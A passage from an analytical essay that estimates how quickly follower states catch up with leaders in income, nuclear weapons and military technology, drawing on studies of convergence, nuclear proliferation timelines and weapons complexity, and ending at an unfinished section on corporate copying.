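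This changes the forecast of parity a great deal. A follower that starts with a ratio of 8 and keeps a 6-point advantage reaches parity in 35 years. If the advantage instead drops to 1 point after nine years, the ratio is still 4.7 when the boom ends, and parity takes 163 years in all.

China is the main exception. It had grown very fast for more than three decades when Pritchett and Summers wrote, and although it has since slowed, it still grows much faster than the world average. For a leading society, this exception may matter more than the median, because one large country that keeps growing can change the balance of power by itself.

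### Have poor countries been catching up since 1990?

Kremer and colleagues tested, for each year from 1960, whether poor countries grew faster than rich ones over the following decade. They regressed annual growth in income per head on the logarithm of starting income, leaving out very small countries and those that depended almost entirely on natural resources. A negative slope means poor countries were catching up. The slope was about +0.5 for 1985–1995 and about −0.7 for 2005–2015. Growth sped up in the poorer three quarters of countries during the 1990s and slowed down in the richest quarter after 2000.

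That convergence was a real change after centuries of divergence, but it is slow. With a slope of −0.7, a country with an eighth of the leader's income at first grows about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the leader, and this advantage shrinks as the gap does. The logarithm of the income ratio falls by 0.7% a year, so it halves in about 99 years. Over that time, a ratio of 8 would fall to 2.8.

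Acemoglu and Molina, in *Converging to Converge?*, argue that the result depends on leaving out country fixed effects, terms that allow each country its own long-run level of income. With them included, countries approach their own levels quickly in every period since 1960, closing at least 10% of the remaining gap each year, and there is no recent shift towards convergence. Kremer and colleagues accept those estimates, and they withdrew an earlier claim that the fixed effects are unstable, after Acemoglu and Molina showed that it was wrong. But they object that fixed effects set aside the lasting differences between countries, which they wanted to follow over time.

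Kremer and colleagues seem to have asked the better question for a leader watching its followers, because the leader wants to know whether the gap is closing. Acemoglu and Molina's version does suggest why a fast-growing follower might stop well short of parity: it was approaching its own ceiling.

Kremer and colleagues warned against extrapolating their trend, and later data support this warning. The World Bank (2026) expects that by 2028, developing economies other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap in income per head. Fortune (2026), citing the same forecast, reports that almost half of developing economies have not narrowed it since 2019. According to an earlier World Bank forecast (2026), about one in four were poorer per head at the end of 2025 than in 2019. China and India hold more than a third of the world's people, so recent income growth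 looks quite different for the typical person than for the typical country.

### Japan, the Soviet Union and South Korea

Japan is the standard example of rapid catch-up, but even its success came late. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, its new government set out to learn from the West. In 1883, manufactures were still only about a fifth of exports. Their share tripled by 1896 and stayed at around 60% until the Second World War. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) compared 37 countries and regions and found no other with a similar shift.

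Their explanation is that Japanese people became able to read how the new industries worked. They calculate from library catalogues in 33 languages that 84% of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. There were few in Japanese as well, and the language had no words for much of what translators needed to describe. When a Japanese lord wanted to learn about cotton spinning in the 1850s, he had to have an English book translated into Dutch, which his adviser could read. The translation took a year, and the lord's mill opened eleven years after the adviser was hired.

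The government dealt with the vocabulary first. Its Institute of Barbarian Books published an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, so "telegraph" became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message". Japanese went from gaining about 100 new words a year to gaining over 1,000 by the 1870s. Translators had translated only 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. Juhász and colleagues found that 74% of the translators they could identify from 1870 to 1885 worked for the government. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

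Juhász and colleagues tested whether the books mattered by measuring how much each industry stood to gain from British technology. They compared the wording of the industry's English manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Cotton textiles scored high and charcoal scored low. In Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared only after the books became available. Other regions didn't show it on average, though those that spoke one of the four main technical languages showed a weaker version.

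The timing of the surge doesn't settle whether translation caused it. Juhász and colleagues argue that most of the other Meiji reforms were in place by 1875, too early to explain a surge that began in 1883. But some reforms take years to have an effect. Japan made schooling compulsory in 1872, and the first children to benefit were reaching working age in the mid-1880s. Educated workers would also have helped most in the industries with the most new technology. Juhász and colleagues treat schooling as part of the same effort, and regard access to technical books as necessary but not sufficient. Their study is therefore good evidence for Abramovitz's general view, but weaker evidence that translation was the decisive part.

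Japan's income caught up much more slowly than its reputation suggests. Comin and Hobijn put it at 42% of the average for today's rich countries in 1870, 56% in 1920 and 126% in 1980. That ratio tripled in 110 years because Japan's income grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than theirs. Yet Japan became dangerous to richer countries decades before its income matched theirs. In 1905 it destroyed most of a Russian fleet with battleships bought from Britain, and in 1941 it attacked the United States.

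The Soviet Union's spurt, which began with its first five-year plan in 1928, comes closest to what Gerschenkron described. The state forced up investment by holding down consumption, built very large plants and hired American firms to design some of them, including the tractor factory at Stalingrad. Angus Maddison estimated that income per head grew by about 5% a year from 1928 to 1937. The state also seized grain from the countryside, which contributed to a famine in 1932 and 1933 that killed millions. Soviet income per head never rose much above a third of the American level, but the country tested an atomic bomb 21 years after the first plan began.

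South Korea came much closer to parity. According to Comin and Hobijn, income per head in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore grew by around 6% a year from 1960 to 1995, which is nearly an eightfold rise. A leader growing by 2% a year doubles its income in that time, so one that starts eight times richer ends up about twice as rich. All four had been slow to adopt technologies invented before 1950, often slower than sub-Saharan Africa, yet they adopted later ones about as fast as rich countries did. A forecaster who judged them in 1960 by their record with railways and telephones would have badly underestimated how quickly they would catch up.

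*Engineering Economy*, a policy essay (Ergen, 2026), compares South Korea with Türkiye. South Korea moved from textiles in the 1960s to steel and ships in the 1970s and semiconductors and cars in the 1980s, and each step built skills for the next. Türkiye grew by 7.2% a year from 2002 to 2007, but construction expanded almost twice as fast as manufacturing, and income per head in dollars has stagnated since 2013. Comparing two countries can't show that Türkiye stagnated because of this difference, though its path is a fair example of how most booms end.

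### Two reform efforts that stalled

Qing China also tried to borrow Western technology. During the Self-Strengthening Movement (about 1861 to 1895), officials built arsenals and shipyards, hired foreign engineers and bought warships. Like Japan, China translated foreign books, including through a translation department at the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai. In the mid-1880s, China's two German-built battleships were more powerful than any ship in the Japanese navy. Ten years later, Japan defeated the Chinese fleet and captured one of the two battleships.

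Historians usually blame China's organisation. Provincial governors ran the projects separately, the court was divided over reform, and the examinations for government posts still tested the Confucian classics. China's textile mills also lagged behind Japan's. Juhász and colleagues cite 1910 figures for two kinds of mill, in which Japan produced 96% and 98% as much per unit of capital as Britain, and China produced 79% and 66%.

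Muhammad Ali, who ruled Egypt from 1805 to 1848, started even earlier. He built cotton mills, arsenals and a shipyard, brought in European technicians, sent students to France and had technical books translated. His army twice defeated the army of the Ottoman sultan, his nominal overlord. An Anglo-Ottoman treaty of 1838 outlawed the state monopolies that paid for the factories. In 1840 and 1841, Britain and its allies made him give up Syria and shrink his army, the factories' main customer. Most of the factories soon closed.

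Historians disagree about whether Egypt's industrial revolution was already failing when foreign pressure ended it. Egypt had little fuel, animals drove much of the machinery, and some mills had closed before 1840. In either case, Egypt became a serious military threat within about 25 years and then lost that position within ten, so a forecast for 1850 extrapolated from 1839 would have been wrong.

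### Counting only the successes

Famous cases overstate how often lagging societies catch up, because people discuss the cases where something remarkable happened and leave out hundreds of duller failures. Counting Japan, the Soviet Union and South Korea as successes and Qing China and Egypt as failures would give a success rate of three in five. Suppose that 40 societies try to catch up and 4 succeed, a success rate of 10%. If historians write about all 4 successes and only 6 of the failures, a reader who counts the cases in the books will find a rate of 40%.

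Economists have made this mistake with real data. In 1986 William Baumol studied 16 countries with good records back to 1870 and found that the countries that were poorer in 1870 had since closed nearly all of the gap. Bradford DeLong replied in 1988 that these countries had good records largely because they had become rich. He instead chose countries by how rich they were in 1870, which added Argentina, Chile, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, among others, and removed Japan. After allowing for errors in the early figures, he found little sign of convergence. Abramovitz drew on the same set of 16 countries, so the rapid catch-up he found after 1950 calls for the same caution.

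The remedy is to define the group by what a forecaster could have known at the start and follow every member. The World Bank's count of 13 out of 101 does this for countries that already had middle incomes in 1960. Nobody has a comparable count for the nineteenth century. Juhász and Steinwender report in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* that states tried a wide variety of policies to industrialise, and that research on how well they worked is still limited.

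A leader with many followers faces a greater risk than the base rate for one follower suggests. If each of ten followers has a 13% chance of rising to high income within about 50 years, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Their chances aren't entirely independent, because wars, trade and commodity prices affect many countries at once. If followers tend to succeed or fail together, the figure is lower.

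## How long does a state take to build nuclear weapons once it decides to?

Of the 17 states that Hymans counts as deciding to build a nuclear explosive, three had one within five years and seven within ten. Poorer countries usually need much longer than that to catch up in income. China and India both built a nuclear explosive while still very poor. But six of those seven states started before 1970, and most later projects either took longer or failed.

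The years below come from Hymans's chart. They run from the decision until the first successful test or usable weapon, or until the state gave up. Iran's run to 2011, shortly before he published.

| Start | State | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | United States | Succeeded | 3 |
| 1945 | Soviet Union | Succeeded | 4 |
| 1946 | Britain | Succeeded | 6 |
| 1954 | France | Succeeded | 6 |
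| 1955 | China | Succeeded | 9 |
| 1958 | Israel | Succeeded | 15 |
| 1964 | India | Succeeded | 10 |
| 1970 | Libya | Abandoned | 33 |
| 1970 | South Korea | Abandoned | 8 |
| 1972 | Pakistan | Succeeded | 18 |
| 1974 | South Africa | Succeeded | 5 |
| 1974 | Yugoslavia | Abandoned | 13 |
| 1978 | Brazil | Abandoned | 12 |
| 1980 | North Korea | Succeeded | 29 |
| 1982 | Iraq | Abandoned | 9 |
| 1985 | Iran | Open in 2011 | 26 |
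| 2001 | Syria | Abandoned | 6 |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded. Hymans gives their average time as about seven years, though the whole-year values in the chart average 7.6. Three of the ten later projects succeeded, taking about 17 years on average.

None of the 17 got the bomb in less than three years. Most specialists had expected projects to get faster, and as late as 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, wrote that any well-industrialised society with enough determination could do it in less than three years.

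Hymans's explanation for the slower pace of later nuclear projects is that many rulers managed their scientists badly. He also considered other explanations. Differences in experience with civilian nuclear technology don't seem to explain the delays, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started when the field was new and finished within six years, whereas most later states had already run a research reactor for years. The choice of bomb material explains little, since states have succeeded with both of the usual ones. Wavering leaders don't always cause delay either. Several French prime ministers tried to bury the decision of 1954, but France still tested a bomb in February 1960.

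### Giving up is an outcome too

A forecast of when a state will get the bomb has to allow for the chance that it gives up. Here is where the 17 projects stood after 5, 10 and 20 years. All the abandoned projects began in 1970 or later.

| Years after the decision | Succeeded, of all 17 | Succeeded, of the 10 begun since 1970 | Abandoned | Still running, of all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
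| 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The base rate of success within ten years is therefore 41% for all projects on the list and 10% for those begun since 1970. South Africa's was the only one of these later projects to succeed in that time.

A project that has run for ten years without producing a bomb may still produce one. Of the seven states with such projects, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea eventually succeeded. Libya, Yugoslavia and Brazil gave up, and the outcome of Iran's project had not yet been decided.

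It is easy to get the later projects badly wrong by treating an abandoned one like a patient who moves away during a medical trial. Statisticians have a standard method for such patients, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which drops them from the count and assumes that they would have fared like everyone who stayed. Applied to the ten later projects, it works like this. South Africa succeeds in year 5 as one of ten, which leaves 90% without a bomb. Five projects then drop out. Pakistan succeeds in year 18 as one of the four that remain, and North Korea in year 29 as one of two. The estimated chance of success within 29 years is

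1 − 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 66%.

Only three of the ten succeeded. The 66% would apply only in a world where no state ever gives up, and it assumes that the states that gave up had been doing as well as the others. To estimate how likely a new project is to produce a bomb, a leader should start from 30%, or 40% if Iran were to succeed.

The same record can be expressed as a hazard rate, the chance per year that a running project succeeds or is abandoned. The ten later projects ran for 159 years in total, with three successes and six abandonments, or about 1.9% and 3.8% a year. The seven earlier projects had seven successes in 53 years, or about 13% a year. These average success rates are too high for a project's first two years, when no state has ever succeeded, and too low for some later years.

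### How much can 17 cases support?

With so few cases, the true chances could be very different from the observed rates. One success in ten projects is a rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. If the true chance were 45%, ten projects would produce one success or none only 2.5% of the time, so a chance higher than that fits the count poorly. For the whole list, the 95% interval is 4% to 43% for success within five years and 18% to 67% for success within ten years.

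Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the projects were independent. Pakistan was responding to India, and a Pakistani network later supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea.

The fall in the success rate is still unlikely to be pure chance. If the starting date made no difference and the ten successes had fallen among the 17 projects at random, all seven early projects would have succeeded about 0.6% of the time. (The real figure is a little higher, since anyone who picks a dividing year after seeing the results will tend to find a sharper contrast. But 1970 is a natural choice, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force that year.)

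The evidence that successful projects have slowed down is weaker. If three of the ten successes were picked at random, the chance that their average time would be at least as long as that of the three later ones is about 7% (8 of 120 possible combinations). Leaving out North Korea lowers the later average from 17 years to 11.5. South Africa was also faster than every earlier state except the United States and the Soviet Union.

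### Do the results depend on the coding?

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that nuclear programmes have ambiguous start and completion dates, and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold with different dates. Hymans concedes that all lists of such dates are quite unreliable, but adds that the others he knows of show the same basic trends.

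Hymans edited a list from Singh and Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), which divides the path to nuclear weapons into three stages. He removed Argentina because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He added Syria, whose project came to light only in 2007, and Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered a project in 1974. He also dated North Korea's success to 2009 because he regards its 2006 test as a failure.

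These changes make little difference. Putting Argentina back in and taking Yugoslavia and Syria out would change the later success rate from three in ten to three in nine. Counting North Korea's first test would cut the later average by one year.

The Yugoslav case does point to a more serious problem. Hymans suspects that Singh and Way classed the project as mere exploration because it failed. If researchers have treated other failures the same way, the success rates are too high. The early rate could be especially affected, because Hymans leaves out Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland as states that only explored nuclear weapons. If all three actually had dedicated projects that failed, the early success rate would fall to seven in ten. A lead that large over the later projects would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the decline would be much less certain.

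Other lists draw the line between interest and a real project in different places. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, finds that about 31 countries at least explored the idea, 17 launched weapons programmes and ten acquired weapons, although another published summary of Bleek counts 16 programmes. The political scientist Vipin Narang counts at least 29, 19 and ten in the same categories, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. On these counts, between 53% and 63% of dedicated projects succeeded, but only about a third of the countries that showed an interest acquired weapons. A leader that has seen signs of interest but no firm evidence of a decision should start from the one-third figure.

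The individual dates are also open to argument. The chart seems to subtract one calendar year from another. Hymans dates the French decision to 26 December 1954 and the test to 13 February 1960, a span of five years and seven weeks, yet France counts as six. Some larger changes are possible:

- The Soviet Union takes six or seven years if the clock starts with its wartime research.
- South Africa takes eight if it starts with the research on supposedly peaceful explosives that the government approved in 1971.
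- Israel takes nine if it had usable devices by the war of 1967, as many historians think. Hymans's 15 years end in about 1973.
- India takes 34 if the end point is its first declared weapons tests, in 1998. It called the device it tested in 1974 a "peaceful nuclear explosive".
- Pakistan takes 26 if the end point is its first test, also in 1998. Hymans's 18 years end in about 1990.

Between six and eight projects therefore succeeded within ten years, depending on which of these changes one accepts. The number that succeeded within five years is less certain and could be as low as one. Whichever changes one accepts, South Africa's is the only project begun since 1970 that succeeded within ten years.

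Iran is hard to classify. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had halted its weapons work in 2003, which would mean it abandoned the project after 18 years. But Iran kept much of the technology, and Iraq had already shown that a state can rebuild a project after a setback.

In 2025, after the strikes on Iran, the political scientist Nicholas Miller said that states that acquired nuclear weapons had taken about ten years on average, according to Dartmouth's *How difficult is building a nuclear weapon?* This agrees with Hymans's list, where the ten successes average 10.5 years. The average is a poor forecast for a state starting today because it leaves out every state that failed and combines early projects, which averaged under eight years, with later ones, which averaged over 17. The median is only 7.5 years, so half of the successful states took at least a quarter less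 time than the average.

### If the technology got easier, why did projects get slower?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, seems to contradict Hymans. He studied how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge, a machine that can produce material for bombs, and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic version without foreign help. Earlier secret studies by the American and British governments supported this conclusion. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the work, Kemp says that his team examined 21 programmes and spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He thinks technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The projects Hymans studied began to slow down and fail in the same period.

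I don't want to treat this as a simple clash, because the two were measuring different things.

Kemp studied only centrifuge development, while Hymans studied whole weapons projects, which also require a working weapon and an organisation that holds together for years. Kemp counts Italy and Sweden as successes because they mastered the centrifuge, but they never built a bomb and aren't in Hymans's list.

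The kind of state that starts a project has also changed. Suppose better tools cut the time a well-run state needs from 6 years to 4, and a badly run state from 25 years to 15. If only well-run states start projects in the early period and only badly run ones in the later period, the average time rises from 6 years to 15, even though the work has become easier for both kinds of state.

Kemp says that most countries able to build nuclear weapons have stopped short, typically because they value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States. Hymans likewise thinks that most leaders shy away from the final decision. The later cases therefore probably come from the smaller group of states that went ahead, many of them isolated or poorly governed.

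Kemp and Hymans still disagree about how often bad organisation holds a weapons programme back. Kemp agrees that a state must know how to run a research programme, but he thinks a lack of this skill was the limiting factor only in Libya and possibly Iraq. Hymans thinks it explains the general slowdown. The failed programmes don't easily show who is right, because other countries helped stop several of them. For instance, South Korea gave up under American pressure, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor.

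Forecasters may not be able to apply the 10% rate since 1970 to a rich and well-organised state, because none of the ten later projects belonged to an advanced industrial economy. If Japan or Germany decided to build a bomb, the three to six years that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France needed would probably be a better guide, though that might be too long because much of the groundwork is already in place. Nobody has tested this. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan writes that how quickly governments with different starting levels could build a weapon is "poorly understood". Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, writes that Sagan doubts any general measure of it is possible.

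### Does it matter how a state goes about it?

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that a state's chance of success depends on which of four strategies it follows. A sprinter builds the bomb openly and as fast as it can. A sheltered pursuer works under the protection of a major power that tolerates the project. A hider puts secrecy ahead of speed, because it expects others to stop the project if they find it. A hedger develops useful technology but deliberately stops short of a weapon.

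The counts for sprinters and sheltered pursuers below come from MIT's account of Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*. The count for hiders comes from Switzer's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Seeking The Bomb*. The average times combine Narang's categories with Hymans's dates.

| Strategy | States that succeeded | Success rate | Average years to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | 6 of 6 | 6.3 |
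| Sheltered pursuit | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | 3 of 3 | 20.7 |
| Hiding | South Africa | 1 of 10 | 5 |

Hedgers have no comparable rate, because a state that builds a bomb is no longer hedging. But their preparations shorten the time they would need to build one later. Japan and West Germany hedged in case American protection failed. Sweden and Switzerland had no formal ally, and hedged while divided at home over whether to go further.

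The very large differences in success don't show that a hider would have done better by sprinting, because states choose a strategy to suit their circumstances. Switzer explains that sprinting is open only to major powers that others can't easily stop, and all of those already have nuclear weapons. Libya, for example, couldn't have made itself safe from attack by working in the open.

The sheltered states' perfect record may also be partly due to how the category is defined. A state counts as sheltered only if its protector lets the work go on, so the category excludes one of the main ways to fail, which is opposition from the protector. Taiwan and South Korea also had a powerful protector, but the United States opposed their projects, and Narang counts them as hiders.

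Some of the classifications are disputed. Khan, in a review of *Seeking the Bomb* for an Islamabad research institute, objects that the United States hardly sheltered Pakistan's project, since it cut off aid in 1979 and imposed sanctions again in 1990. Narang bases his classification on the years in between, when Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Counting Pakistan as a hider would raise the hiders' success rate to two in eleven, which is still low. India's classification is also unclear, since MIT lists it as a sprinter but Khan reports that the book uses it as an example of a hedger. India may have been each at different times, in which case the date of its decision is uncertain too.

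The figure for hiders is also weak because it covers only the projects that came to light. South Africa announced its weapons in 1993, after it had dismantled them. If other states tried and gave up without being discovered, the true success rate is lower than one in ten.

Shaw reports that Narang expects many future projects to be hidden. One in ten is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the chance that a vulnerable state starting in secret today will succeed, with the same wide interval as before. That rate is low in large part because other states discovered projects and stopped them, so a leader that can do neither should give more weight to the sprinters, who all succeeded within ten years.

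## How far behind have followers been in other strategic technologies?

In the main technology races of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union finished within about five years of each other, and sometimes within months. Other countries were usually much further behind. China first put a person in orbit 42 years after the Soviet Union, and fielded its first missile able to reach the whole United States about 22 years after the first American ICBM entered service.

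A country that decides late to build a technology can finish quickly and still be far behind the leader. China built an atomic bomb nine years after deciding to, but 19 years after the United States built its first.

| Technology | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 (3 years later) | Britain, November 1957 (5 years) |
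| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 (4 months) | France, November 1965 (8 years) |
| ICBM in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 (4 months) | China, 1981 (about 22 years) |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 (10 months) | China, October 2003 (42 years) |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a longer table of such races, which adds the atomic bomb and missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. He puts the gaps between the two superpowers in the six races at 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months, and concludes that a few months to a few years is typical. Most of his dates hold up, but several depend on what one counts:

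- The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in August 1953, nine months after the American test. Bostrom's 36 months run to 1955, when it tested one that got most of its power from fusion.
- His one-month gap in crewed spaceflight compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit with Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, which never reached orbit. John Glenn's orbit came nine months after Shepard's flight.
- He defines an ICBM as a missile in service, but his date for China, 1971, is the year of a first test flight. North Korea's date, 2006, is the year of a launch that failed within a minute. It first flew an ICBM successfully in 2017.
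- His table covers only states that have built nuclear weapons, so it leaves out Japan, which launched a satellite ten weeks before China.

Which country counts as first can depend on the event chosen, since the Soviet Union tested an ICBM before the United States but put one into service later.

A country's lag in one technology is also a poor guide to its lag in the next. France tested an atomic bomb more than four years before China, but China tested a hydrogen bomb before France. China took two years and eight months to get from the first to the second, while France took eight and a half years.

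### Why the top two finish so close together

The superpowers finished close together largely because they were already working on the same technologies. The American government announced in July 1955 that it would launch a satellite, and a Soviet scientist announced plans for a Soviet one four days later. When Sputnik went up, the Americans had rockets nearly ready.

A lag has two parts:

lag = (follower's start − leader's start) + (follower's duration − leader's duration).

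If two countries start a project together and take 36 and 40 months, the lag is four months. If the follower still takes 40 months but starts only when it sees the leader succeed, the lag is 40 months. The United States was already working on a satellite when Sputnik launched, so the four months between Sputnik and the first American satellite are almost no guide to how fast a country without a satellite program could copy one.

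Rivals can develop the same technology within a few years of each other without copying. British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, by the early 1970s but kept them secret. Academics independently published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

The gap between the leader and its followers also depends on the number of rivals. Suppose the finishing dates of several equally good projects are drawn from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of five years. With two projects, the expected gap is 5.6 years. With ten, the second is expected to finish only 2.7 years after the first, and the last about 15 years after the first. Luck alone can therefore put one follower close behind the leader and another far behind. Bostrom points out that there are rarely more than a handful of serious competitors,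 so the gap between the top two usually won't disappear.

The lag of the leader's nearest rival is the right base rate for a country already developing the technology, but it would be far too short for one that hasn't started.

### Have weapons become harder to copy?

The spread of technology has sped up over the very long run. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, and Europeans didn't learn how until the eighteenth century. But *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that the most advanced weapons have become harder to copy since the late nineteenth century.

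Gilli and Gilli argue that copying a weapon is easier than inventing one only if the follower can acquire the necessary industry and skills fairly cheaply and learn how the leader did it before the weapon becomes obsolete. They think growing complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million.

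The number of problems can grow faster than the number of parts, because parts can interfere with one another. A set of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so an aircraft with 300,000 parts has 1,000 times as many parts as one with 300, but about a million times as many pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, so counting pairs overstates the difficulty, but it shows why putting the parts together can be harder than making them.

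Complexity also spreads the knowledge among more people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could take only a small part of the knowledge. Even the country that developed a technology can forget how to make it. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its own warheads, because it had kept few records and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had left.

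More complex weapons also require more absorptive capacity. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but its machine tools weren't accurate enough to make them. It later bought better tools from abroad. The Gillis told Washington Post readers that they needn't be quite so worried about Chinese theft of military technology.

Their evidence comes mainly from two cases, one of which is the naval race between Britain and Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every existing one obsolete. Germany matched the British ships within three to five years, even though it had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships and the head of its navy had obstructed research on the new type of engine. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots hit, compared with 2.3% of German ones.

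The other case is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China began work on its own stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Although it had foreign investment, cyber-espionage and a fast-growing military budget, Gilli and Gilli still judged the aircraft inferior to the F-22 some twenty years later.

Germany and China differed in their starting points as well as in the complexity of what they were copying. Gilli and Gilli treat China as the easier case for copying, partly because its economy grew by 3,092% from 1991 to 2017, whereas Germany's grew by 88% from 1890 to 1916. But growth rates don't show how advanced a country was to begin with. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, and its steelmaker Krupp produced better armour than the British. China in the 1990s was still poor, so its longer lag could reflect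 that starting point as much as the complexity of the aircraft.

Japan makes a better comparison because it was rich and technically advanced the second time it tried to catch up. Gilli and Gilli say that its navy relied mostly on British-built ships in 1905 and had ships that outdid Britain's by 1913. (That date is a little early, since the *Kongō*, which joined the fleet that year, came from a British yard.) In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan developed a fighter from the F-16 with American help, but it was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

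In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley accepted the argument for very advanced systems that draw on many industries, but said it didn't obviously apply to cruise and ballistic missiles, which many industrialised countries can make. This is probably the most important objection for a leader worried about grave harm, because a follower doesn't need the best missile to threaten a city.

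Farley also pointed out that China trailed only the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied to him in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). His observation doesn't seem to weaken their case much, because China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, almost twelve years after the F-22. If China was second, then the runner-up was behind by more than twice the longest lag between the superpowers in Bostrom's table.

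### Money and organisation

*International Security*, which published the article, later printed responses from two other scholars and the Gillis' reply in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019). One of the two, Michael Horowitz, had already proposed in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) his own explanation of why military innovations spread at different speeds.

Horowitz looks at how much an innovation costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. A state that can't meet both demands will adopt it late or not at all. Aircraft carriers are expensive, and to use them a navy built around battleships has to retrain its crews, change its tactics and promote different officers. Few countries have ever operated a large carrier fleet. Nuclear weapons also cost a great deal, but a government can set up a new organisation to build them and leave most of its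 army as it was, so the main limits are money and industry.

This only partly fits the nuclear record, because China and India funded their nuclear programs while very poor, and Hymans blames bad management for many of the delays.

Horowitz also tested the organisational half of his theory on 233 terrorist groups. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it disrupts a group used to working in other ways. He therefore expected older groups to adopt it less often, and found that they did. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, objected to how he measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 were founded after the 11 September 2001 attacks and may have formed intending to use it.

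Horowitz answered that his main prediction concerned groups founded before and after 1981, when the tactic appeared. The difficulty remains, because groups founded later also had more examples to learn from. When the Gillis allowed for how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the test. They still agreed that organisation affects how military innovations spread in general.

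### China's fighter engines

A large country can lag behind in fighter engines for a long time even if it is determined to catch up. According to Gilli and Gilli, self-taught people in the early twentieth century could design and assemble an aircraft engine in a repair shop. Now only a handful of producers can make an advanced one.

China intended its J-20 fighter to use a Chinese engine, the WS-15, but the engine wasn't ready. The aircraft first flew with a Russian engine and then with an older Chinese design, the WS-10C (The Aviationist, *China’s J-20A Prototype Captured in First Clear Image with WS-15 Engine*, 2024). The WS-15 reportedly failed trials in 2019. In March 2023, an official at the state engine company said the WS-15 was ready for mass production (Kadidal and Narayanan, *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*).

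Almost three years later, a single flight with the engine was still news. Defense Magazine's *Chinese J-20 Stealth Fighter Completes Key WS-15 Engine Flight* (2026) reports that a J-20A in the yellow paint the manufacturer typically uses for production tests and prototypes flew with WS-15s on 24 January 2026. The engine was therefore probably close to regular production by early 2026, but the official's announcement had been a poor guide to the timing.

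By published estimates, the WS-15 is at least as powerful as the F-22's engine. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* gives it a maximum thrust of roughly 161 to 180 kilonewtons, compared with more than 156 for the American engine. According to 19FortyFive, such figures come from Chinese analysts and Western observers and are not official. Thrust figures also don't show how long an engine lasts or how often it needs maintenance, which determine how many aircraft can fly on a given day, and outsiders have little evidence about either.

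China's WS-15 engine roughly matches the F-22's engine, which is now old. The F-22 first flew in September 1997, and clear pictures of a J-20A prototype with the WS-15 appeared in September 2024. The lag is therefore 27 years, or perhaps a year less, since the prototype had probably flown before anyone photographed it clearly.

However, China put the J-20 into service without waiting for the WS-15 engine. A forecaster who assumed the fighter needed that engine would have predicted its entry into service about ten years too late. A lag in one component delays the whole weapon only if the follower can't buy a substitute or accept a worse one.

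### How fast companies copy one another

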